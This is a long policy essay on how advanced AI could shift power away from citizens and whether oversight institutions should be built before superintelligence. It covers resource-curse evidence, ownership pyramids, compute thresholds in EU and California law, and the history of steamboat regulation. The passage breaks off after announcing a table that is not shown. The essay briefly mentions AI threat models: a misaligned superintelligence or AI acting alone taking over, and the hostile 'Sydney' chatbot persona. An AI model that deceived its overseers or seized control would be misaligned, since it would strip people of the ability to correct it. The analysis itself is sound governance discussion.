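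Researchers disagree about whether rulers spend the money on generous welfare to buy loyalty or keep it for themselves. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, found examples of both. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty.

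Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers prefer to keep the money, but they build welfare states when that threat is credible. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. The ruler could return to repression once the threat had passed, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones might prevent it from arising at all.

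Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cautions that other countries may find Norway's example hard to copy, because it already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil.

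Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), they would take it as a sign that the curse had taken hold. That share is a poor warning sign on its own. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's figure for oil, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The World Bank blames that poverty on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

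The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the intelligence curse. State revenue that does not depend on citizens is dangerous where government is already unaccountable, but much less so where voters, courts and the press are strong. An established democracy that came to rely on AI for its revenue would have better prospects than Equatorial Guinea had.

But even Norway is only a partial test. Most of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, most Norwegian adults still work, and people staff the army and the ministries. AI might patrol streets and process benefit claims, which oil cannot do. Oil also runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare for a time when they will need productive citizens again, while a government funded by AI would have no such reason.

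### What votes, shares and AI tools could protect

A person's right to vote does not depend on having a job. Retired people no longer work for pay, but few politicians in a democracy would dare to abolish their pensions. This is a strong reply to the claim that people must be useful to have influence.

It has limits, though. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that countries with regular, fair elections can still be very unequal in power and wealth, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain AI and the companies behind it. That goes too far, since democratic governments have built welfare states and broken up monopolies. A more serious problem is that elections only work if officials count the votes and soldiers obey the winner. Kulveit and colleagues also think elections could continue but matter less if politicians relied on AI systems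 to recommend, write and interpret laws.

People might also keep influence by owning the machines. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that democracies could become unstable if workers own little capital, and mentions Norway's fund as a counterexample. But people can own shares in a company without controlling it. Carvalho describes how investors build pyramids of companies. An investor with 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls all three but has a claim to only 13% of the third company's profits. Ordinary shareholders could receive the other 87% and still have no say in how that company used its AI.

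AI could also make citizens more effective. Ancient Athenians had time for politics partly because slaves did much of the work, and *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that machines could now give many people that time without enslaving anyone. Carvalho replies that this future depends on democracy surviving the concentration of wealth that comes with it. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI so they can keep up with an automated executive. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) argues that AI systems could help citizens deliberate and hold officials to account, if citizens control the models, the data and how others use the results. Without that control, the same systems could help governments manipulate and watch people.

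Making powerful AI widely available is also dangerous. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), from the American think tank FAI, expects this to be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which led to civil wars before stronger nation-states emerged. Drago and Laine accept that widely available AI could help terrorists, so they want better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks before it spreads. They oppose putting AI under a single authority, because whoever ran that authority would hold the power they fear. An oversight institution could become a danger too if it controlled the technology instead of inspecting it.

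### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see that they are losing influence are likely to protest, form coalitions and demand new laws. They may even react before the technology arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by all withdrawing their money at once. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the AI itself does.

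This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, but it is little help in predicting who would win. Strikes and protests work best while employers and rulers still need people, and people may organize too late. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves.

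Resistance also requires knowledge, and Carvalho describes how people might lose it. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of entrants in programming contests, while its predecessor had matched the median entrant. A student who reads about this may decide not to learn programming. If many students do the same, the next group of programmers is weaker, so firms have more reason to use AI, which discourages more students. Myerson adds that an employer may prefer to train a machine because a trained employee can demand higher pay. He suggests taxing AI to subsidize education.

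The evidence for such a collapse is thin so far. Carvalho acknowledges that AI has made people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and programming. People can also respond to AI in different ways, as players of the board game Go did. The champion Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other players studied the program's moves and changed how they played. In 2023 a human beat a top Go program by exploiting its weaknesses.

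AI could also change which beliefs survive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that very harmful ideologies used to limit their own spread by weakening the communities that believed in them. An ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves would not face that limit. Their best example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then easily imitate it. The harm was small, and developers now adjust their models to prevent such behavior, so people could still correct the problem.

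Losing work could harm communities in other ways. Myerson thinks people find dignity in work that resembles what respected adults did when they were young, so children in a town that loses most of its jobs may grow up without examples to follow. Carvalho fears a spiral in which unemployment weakens work habits and leads to more automation. He considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent, but colonial governments also took land and children by force, so that history is a poor guide to what job losses alone would do.

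### Which changes would be hardest to undo

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence would be effectively irreversible, because people would need influence to regain it. Their argument is stronger for some changes than for others.

Taxes and benefits are fairly easy to change while voters still control the government. *Position* (2026) argues that countries should tax AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A late tax would still help if voters could force the government to adopt it.

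A firm that dismisses its accountants can hire them back the following year, but a country that stops training accountants altogether would take longer to recover their skills. If careers last 40 years, half of its accountants will have retired after 20 years, leaving fewer people to teach new ones. By then, laws and accounts might also be too complex for anyone to follow without AI, so the country couldn't switch its AI systems off without halting its administration.

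Concentrated ownership is even harder to undo, because owners can spend their wealth defending it. Governments have still taxed large fortunes and broken up large companies. They could do this because courts, officials and police carried out their decisions.

Automated police and armies would be the hardest change to reverse, because they could remove people's means of reversing the others. There is already some evidence that automated surveillance helps governments suppress unrest. Research that Carvalho cites found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. If fear of revolt made some oil rulers share their wealth, as Eibl and Hertog argue, this technology weakens one of the few protections that people in autocracies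 have.

Human police officers can still refuse to act on what the cameras show them. A country could preserve that possibility by requiring people to make the decisions in its police and armed forces, even if it automated its offices and factories. But Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to make this requirement risky, because a country that relies on people for its defense may be weaker than a rival that doesn't.

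## The argument for building oversight before superintelligence exists

If a country automates its police and army, its citizens may find the decision very hard to reverse. Advocates of early oversight want inspectors at work before anyone makes choices of that kind. Their argument needs five premises:

1. There is a substantial chance that superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. The changes it brings could outrun the time that institutions take to build.
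3. Nobody could undo some of the resulting harms or shifts of power.
4. Oversight built early would prevent a useful part of them.
5. Its costs, including the cost of mistaken rules, are smaller than that benefit.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, while 4 and 5 claim that early oversight is a good response to it. *We Must Act Now* concludes from the danger that institutions are needed, without arguing for 4 or 5, and its critics mostly object to that step.

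### The chance of superintelligence soon

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century and think it may well begin within a decade. They compare the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year, with that of machine research effort, which is more than thirtyfold a year. The machine figure combines three trends: the computation used to train leading AI models has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms multiply its effect by about three each year, and improvements made after the initial training multiply it by roughly another three.

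While machines do only a little of the world's research, growth in their contribution hardly affects the total. Once their contribution is comparable to that of humans, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the machines' rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Their argument concerns the pace of progress after AI matches human researchers, so it doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive.

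Forecasts of the date have a poor record. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. Good's guess of 1978 is one example. This record is a reason to distrust any particular year, but the early forecasters had no machines that could do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the intelligence explosion as under way once AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 measures something slightly different, but it suggests that the explosion could start soon.

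Nobody can defend a precise probability that superintelligence will arrive in the next ten years, but an estimate below a few percent would be hard to justify, and many specialists would put it far higher. Whether a few percent counts as "substantial" depends on the stakes and the cost of preparing.

### How long institutions take to build

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority over all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, with much weaker powers than he had proposed. By then, the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons.

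Regulating autonomous weapons has taken even longer. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the UN, governments agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Ten years therefore seems a reasonable guess for how long a difficult international agreement takes to negotiate. In that time, an economy grows 1.2-fold at today's rate of about 2% a year, 4-fold at 15% and 14-fold at 30%. At today's rate, 4-fold growth would take about 70 years and 14-fold growth more than 130. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now*, Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

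Governments can move faster than these examples suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of those eleven years disagreeing about who would give up what. President Eisenhower proposed a weaker agency in December 1953, and it existed less than four years later. National governments can also move quickly after a shock. The US Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and within a year the agency's staff were screening passengers across the country. But many people already knew how to screen passengers, whereas far fewer know how to inspect an AI laboratory, and training more inspectors would take time even if Congress acted immediately.

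An emergency would also leave less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of the past century happening ten times as fast while people think and talk at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that pace, the talks on autonomous weapons would have had 16 months to reach their starting point.

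AI might help officials draft and negotiate faster, but law and custom cause some delays. In 2020, an advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which faster computers do not shorten.

Economic growth is also only a rough guide to how much time governments have to prepare. Weak links could hold growth near 2% even while AI's abilities improve quickly. Firms would then be slow to displace workers, so governments would have longer to prepare support for them. But governments might have no extra time to prepare for misuse, since a small group could exploit a powerful system long before most businesses had learned to use it. Premise 2 is therefore more secure when applied to the oversight of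 AI development than to economic policy.

### What nobody could undo

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the argument for preparing only against loss of control. According to that argument, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve their remaining problems. The two agree that some work can wait for this reason. For example, a chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today gains only the few years before AI does it better. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

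MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. People who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government or an AI company. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI acting alone, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power.

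Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting the first norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by about 2027. The politicians and executives in office when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken up their posts years before, so the chance to influence who they are also comes early. Setting rules early carries a risk, because a bad rule written in 2027 could also last 60 years.

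MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They would have to agree before either knows who will win, because afterward the winner would have no reason to sign. Beforehand, a country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first fifth is worth far more to it than the last.

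Overconfidence could spoil such a deal even before the race ends. Suppose each country values resources by their square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as everything. A country that gives itself a 70% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 49%. If both countries give themselves 70%, an even split is just enough to satisfy them. If both give themselves 80%, each demands at least 64%, and no division satisfies both.

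The winner would also have to keep its promise, and it is hard to see who could make a country with superintelligence do so. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, because the United States already had the bomb and would have given it up only once controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection first. Inspectors can help rivals trust each other during a race, but they probably can't enforce a bargain after one side has won.

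Premise 3 is strong for seizures of power and automated armies but weak for taxes and benefits, because voters can change those later. Advocates therefore have a better case for overseeing how companies develop powerful AI and how states use it than for creating an authority to manage its effects on jobs.

### When early oversight is worth its cost

Premises 4 and 5 are easier to test as a single decision. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives in the period under discussion, and *L* the loss it would cause without oversight. Early oversight would avert a share *q*₁ of that loss, and oversight that began only after the danger was plain would avert *q*₂. If early oversight costs *C* more than late oversight, governments should act early if:

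*p*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*L* > *C*

The benefit of acting early depends on the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₂. Building an inspectorate early to avert 40% of the loss would be a poor investment if building it late could avert 39%.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. In both cases the loss is $50 trillion, and early oversight costs an extra $310 billion over ten years: $10 billion for the inspectorate and $300 billion in output lost to slower innovation. The United States would lose $300 billion if rules left its GDP 0.1% lower for ten years.

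| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival (*p*) | 20% | 5% |
| Share averted by early oversight (*q*₁) | 15% | 8% |
| Share averted by late oversight (*q*₂) | 5% | 6% |
| Expected benefit of acting early | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Extra cost (*C*) | $310 billion | $310 billion |
| Better choice | Act early | Wait |

Reasonable people could believe either set of numbers. In case A, early oversight is worthwhile if it averts at least 3.1 percentage points more of the loss than late oversight would. In case B, the threshold is 12.4 points.

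Almost all of the extra cost of early oversight comes from slower innovation. If governments in case B set up the inspectorate but held back any rule that would slow the industry until they saw a need for it, the extra cost would fall to $10 billion. Even if this approach averted only half a percentage point more of the loss than late oversight, the expected benefit would be $12.5 billion. A pessimist about oversight could therefore still support a small, early body with the staff and legal powers to act later.

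MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that much preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. But unlike an insurance premium, the cost of a regulation isn't known in advance. Even the prospect of a rule can do harm. Galasso and Luo, cited in Gans (2024), found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product-liability law might be extended.

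Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone can set *L* so high that almost any advantage of early oversight would justify it. But *q*₁ could be smaller than *q*₂, in which case a larger *L* strengthens the case for waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rules without international agreement could favor the countries that ignore them, which may be the least careful. An inspectorate could also approve a dangerous system and make everyone less watchful. The main dispute about premise 4 is therefore whether early oversight would reduce the danger at all, which estimating *L* can't settle.

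### Adopting a technology while its harms are uncertain

The decision rule treats acting early and waiting as the only choices, but governments can also allow a new technology to be adopted gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that can learn about a technology's risks while adopting it. In their model, adoption should be gradual and speed up over time.

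A made-up example shows how waiting can raise the expected gain from a decision. A hospital group is considering an AI tool that it cannot remove once its staff depend on it. The tool has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth $10 million a year for ten years, or $100 million in all, and a 20% chance of causing a net loss of $300 million. If the group adopts the tool now, the expected gain is 80% of $100 million minus 20% of $300 million, or $20 million. If it waits a year while a trial elsewhere reveals whether the tool is harmful, it gives up $10 million of benefits but can avoid the loss by not adopting a harmful tool. The expected gain is then 80% of $90 million, or $72 million.

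The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, counterintuitively, that faster improvement calls for slower adoption if damages are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. The hospital example suggests why. If the tool improves quickly, most of its benefits and possible damage come in later years, so by skipping the first year the group gives up only a small part of the total benefit and avoids a much larger possible loss.

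In this model, unregulated companies would adopt AI too quickly because other people bear some of the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. A rule strict enough for AI that controls a power grid would needlessly hold back AI that designs video games.

These results only partly support premise 5. Somebody has to try the technology for others to learn from it, and some harms don't show up in a small trial. The model is also about adopting a technology that already exists. A superintelligence could be dangerous inside the laboratory before any customer adopted it, and slow adoption would not protect against that.

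Regulators may also know much less than the company they regulate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits as it works, and repeatedly decides whether to continue. The rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer might learn, resembles a "regulatory sandbox", in which the developer pays no extra tax on additional research until it reaches a hard limit. A tax on each step would give the developer a reason to stop unrelated to its findings. A regulator can therefore choose a sensible kind of rule without knowing what the developer will learn, but still needs some knowledge to decide where to set the limit.

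### Acting before anyone understands the technology

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, has bluntly attacked *We Must Act Now*. Axios reported that he mocked the idea that policymakers should build institutions "before they have any idea what they're doing". In the Cato Institute's podcast interview *AI Must We Act Now*, he argued that economists who want to regulate something should first identify a market failure, then show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He thinks the signatories did none of this. He says that if AI does start to destroy jobs, governments can react then.

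In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company that takes a risk with dangerous AI keeps the profit if all goes well, while other people share the harm if it doesn't. This is a textbook market failure, and it applies well to accidents and misuse. It applies less well to job losses, because economies create and destroy jobs all the time, and a firm that replaces workers with cheaper machines may be doing what a healthy market requires.

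Noah Smith, an economics writer, also treats AI's security risks separately from its economic effects. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he explains why he refused to sign the statement. He agrees that AI is a severe security threat that people must act on, but suspects that doing nothing may be right for the economy. He mainly objects to its call to "steer" AI toward complementing humans. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine in 1765, so he could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that machines would soon replace radiologists, but hospitals went on to hire more radiologists.

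Economists also disagree about which jobs AI threatens today. According to Lichtenberg, the economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. The measures differed most on the jobs usually called at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. An official who wanted to favor AI that complements tax preparers would not know how to identify it. Andrew McAfee, who founded a company with Brynjolfsson, welcomed the call to study AI's effects but would not endorse institutions to steer it, as he wrote in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

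Acemoglu replies that AI companies are already steering the technology. In his view, their pursuit of AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Governments that do nothing therefore leave the direction to the companies. His point about who decides is fair, but it does not show that officials could choose better.

The objection from ignorance is thus strong against steering AI to benefit workers but weaker against inspecting AI for dangerous abilities, because inspectors do not need to predict the labor market. *We Must Act Now* uses "institutions" for both, so its supporters and critics often argue about different proposals.

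Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, takes a position between the two sides. His *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* argues that detailed rules for superintelligence are premature, since nobody knows what the systems or their risks will look like. He expects the crucial decisions to come in the years between AGI and superintelligence, when voters will be angry about lost jobs and rival states may be close to war. He thinks governments will then be eager to act but badly placed to do it well. He would use the time before then to protect governments' ability to decide, for instance by bringing in people who understand AI. This seems sensible if those years exist. Leicht acknowledges that his argument does not suit a rapid intelligence explosion, in which governments would have no such interval.

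### What happened with steamboats and nuclear power

Cochrane supports his case with two examples. He is glad that no policymaker decided to steer the steam engine, and he says that those who steered nuclear power destroyed it. The history of steam is more useful than he suggests, because the US government did eventually regulate steam power.

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, by one historian's estimate. Congress passed its first safety law in 1838 but did not pass an effective one until 1852, 45 years after Fulton's launch. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* describes lawmakers who wanted to protect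 passengers without burdening business and who usually acted only after a disaster.

Ignorance about boilers was a problem early on. After an explosion in 1824, a bill in the House called for an inquiry into banning high-pressure engines. A ban would probably have been a mistake, because low-pressure boilers caused more injuries at the time, and high-pressure engines suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful and skilled labor scarce. Many people also believed that boilers exploded because the water inside them split into hydrogen and oxygen. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, which historians consider its first grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, the institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and proved the theory false.

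*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) measured the effects of the two laws. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. It required inspections but set no standard for them, and inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit. The 1852 law made inspectors federal officials and required them to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile traveled were a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend.

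Explosions per mile had already fallen by almost 90% between the mid-1820s and the early 1850s, as mechanics improved engines and crews gained experience. Better water pumps and gauges, which spread at about the same time as the 1852 law, may also explain some of the later gain. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules.

Cochrane is therefore right that steam flourished without early steering, but the case for leaving it alone is only partly right. Research in the 1810s could have corrected false beliefs twenty years sooner, with little burden on anyone. An inspectorate without a good test would have achieved nothing, like the one of 1838. An AI inspectorate could also spend years without a good test, which is a serious concern for premise 4. Most steam explosions killed no more than a few hundred people, and the next boat could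 have a better boiler. Society could survive its disasters and learn from them, which may not be true of superintelligence, according to premise 3.

The claim about nuclear power is partly true but overstates the regulators' role. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that the cost of the buildings that contain reactors more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explain only part of the rise. At some recent plants, workers were only about a thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected. Regulators may share responsibility for this, because inspections and late rule changes can leave construction crews waiting, as can poor project management.

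Nuclear power is still a useful warning about premise 5. A country that builds few reactors may burn more coal, and the people harmed by coal smoke rarely blame a nuclear safety rule. Mistaken AI rules could do similar hidden harm, such as delaying the discovery of a medicine by ten years. These losses belong in *C* in the decision rule, but officials could very easily leave them out.

### Who would shape the rules

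Cochrane also expects AI companies to turn regulation to their own advantage. A company may spend $100 billion on a model that rivals overtake within about six months, so it has a strong reason to keep new competitors out. Requiring government approval before a model is released would help it do so. If approval cost $50 million, it would add 0.05% to the cost of a $100 billion model but use up half the funds of a start-up with $100 million. Economists call it capture when an industry gains this kind of influence over its regulator. Cochrane also fears that officials who approve chatbots in advance would soon use their power to censor them.

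Steamboat owners influenced the law that regulated them. Those on the western rivers pushed for changes in 1852 because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. They persuaded Congress to drop a provision that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. They also supported licenses for engineers, which may have shifted some of the cost of training onto others. Explosions still fell, which shows that a law can protect the public even when the industry gets much of what it wants.

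Oversight can also decay long after a good start. In 1904, the excursion steamer General Slocum caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died. Inspectors had passed the ship a month earlier, even though it lacked working firefighting equipment. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the officials responsible. An AI inspectorate that opened decades before superintelligence arrived would have plenty of time to become careless too.

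AI companies could capture regulators whether governments act early or late, so the risk of capture is not a clear reason to wait. Officials who act early know little and depend on the companies for expertise, which makes them easy to mislead, but those who act late face much richer companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who stand to gain great power from AI to work harder to keep it as their prospects become clearer, so limits that nearly everyone would accept today could become impossible to pass. The best protection is expertise that doesn't come from the companies, which the Franklin Institute provided for steam boilers years before Congress passed a law that worked.

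### Whom the warnings serve

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in the magazine Noema in December 2025 that the story of superintelligence serves the people who tell it. The heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, which makes them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. The story helps to justify enormous investment and, in his view, lets them avoid democratic control. It also draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who must keep to the pace an algorithm sets.

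O'Sullivan and Cochrane both accuse AI companies of warning about danger out of self-interest. Cochrane thinks the companies want regulation that shuts out rivals, while O'Sullivan thinks they want to escape regulation. Both could be right about different companies or different rules. Their disagreement shows that nobody can judge a rule by whether AI companies support it.

A claim also isn't false just because the people making it stand to profit. Many of the people who warn about superintelligence have no AI company to promote, and the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would matter whoever reported it. But some of that evidence comes from companies with a financial interest in it, and METR could publish only a redacted version of what it saw at Anthropic. Outsiders who suspect that the companies exaggerate therefore have good reason to want inspectors who can check their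 claims.

The objection that attention to distant dangers crowds out present ones is harder to answer. Officials have limited time, and work on superintelligence takes hours they could spend on workplace surveillance. The two kinds of work overlap in places, since a body that can demand records from AI companies could use that power for both. But a law that covers only the most powerful models would not protect warehouse workers from surveillance.

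O'Sullivan still suggests government action on AI, including requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system and making international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Both measures would need an organization able to check developers' claims, so a person could reject nearly everything the companies say about superintelligence and still want an oversight institution.

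## Why rules are hard to write when the effects are unknown

O'Sullivan wants developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system, but lawmakers would first have to define safety. They can draw on more than a century of crashes to do this for cars, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the systems that come before it change from month to month. The European Union has already postponed the start of a large part of its AI law.

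### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this difficulty as two problems in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The information problem is that while a technology is new and easy to change, people cannot foresee why they should change it. The power problem is that by the time its effects are plain, firms and households have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

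Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on motor cars worried a great deal about the dust that cars raised from unsealed roads. Smog and heavy traffic came later, when millions of people already lived in places they could reach only by car.

Cars took decades to spread, so governments had time to learn while they could still influence where the roads went. They might have much less time with superintelligence. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI progress became ten times as fast, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A twelve-week public consultation would then span more than two years of progress at today's pace. They conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

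The power problem could also become worse than the one Collingridge described. A country that depends on cars can still replace them if it accepts the cost, but a seizure of power using superintelligence might be permanent. The effects on jobs are closer to Collingridge's case, because people would probably have some years to respond after the damage became visible.

Some writers think the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that it results from decisions and institutions that people can change, and that *The Social Control of Technology* did not present it as hopeless. For instance, a hospital that keeps its staff able to work without an AI tool can stop using it later. The history of steamboats also counts against a strict reading of the dilemma, because boiler explosions fell sharply even though Congress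 acted late.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, raises a different objection, that AI mostly speeds up and alters activities that existing law already covers. It adds that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far. Fraud carried out through a chatbot is still fraud, for example, so lawmakers may know more than they think. This is persuasive for many uses of today's AI, but less so for a company that uses AI to build more powerful AI, because few existing laws were written with that in mind.

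### Four parts of a rule

Dividing a rule into four parts helps show where unknown effects make it hard to write. The target is what lawmakers want to control, and the measure is what officials can observe. The threshold is the level at which the rule applies, and the remedy is what happens when it does.

| | Speed limit near a school | EU rule for the most powerful AI models | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
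| Target | Injuries to children | Models that pose "systemic risk" | The danger comes from something else |
| Measure | Speed of the car | Computation used in training | It stops tracking the danger |
| Threshold | 20 miles an hour | 10^25 operations | It is too high, too low or out of date |
| Remedy | A fine | Inspection, restricted sales and fines | It comes too late, or nobody can apply it |

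A mistake in any one part of a rule can make the whole rule fail. For superintelligence, the target may be the weakest part. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their best systems internally first, and that current reporting laws either cover this poorly or do not specify what companies must report. A rule that takes effect when a company sells a model could therefore miss an intelligence explosion inside the company.

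The remedy can fail even when a government has strong legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which may not deter a developer that expects to earn far more by winning a race. The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

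### Why lawmakers chose computation

The measure and the threshold are easiest to study in laws that regulate AI by the amount of computation used to train it. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set its threshold at $100 million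 in training costs, but the governor vetoed it.

Lawmakers would rather measure danger directly, but they have no agreed way to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that computation is a practical alternative because officials can count it, two inspectors should get the same answer, and developers of the most powerful models cannot do without it. Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a computation threshold can therefore prompt an audit before a dangerous model exists, while sparing small companies that train small models.

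*Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes computation as one of several relevant approximations of what a model can do. The European Commission can also place a model in the stricter category for other reasons, such as how many people use it or how independently it acts. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in that category. Exceeding the EU's threshold therefore creates only a presumption, whereas SB 53's threshold decides which models the law covers. The EU's approach is less likely to miss an unusual model, but it is harder for developers to predict.

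### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep improving algorithms and training data, so AI systems need less computation to reach the same ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimated in February 2026 that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

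Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^25 operations on the day a law takes effect. The table shows how many it would need later if progress continued at a steady rate.

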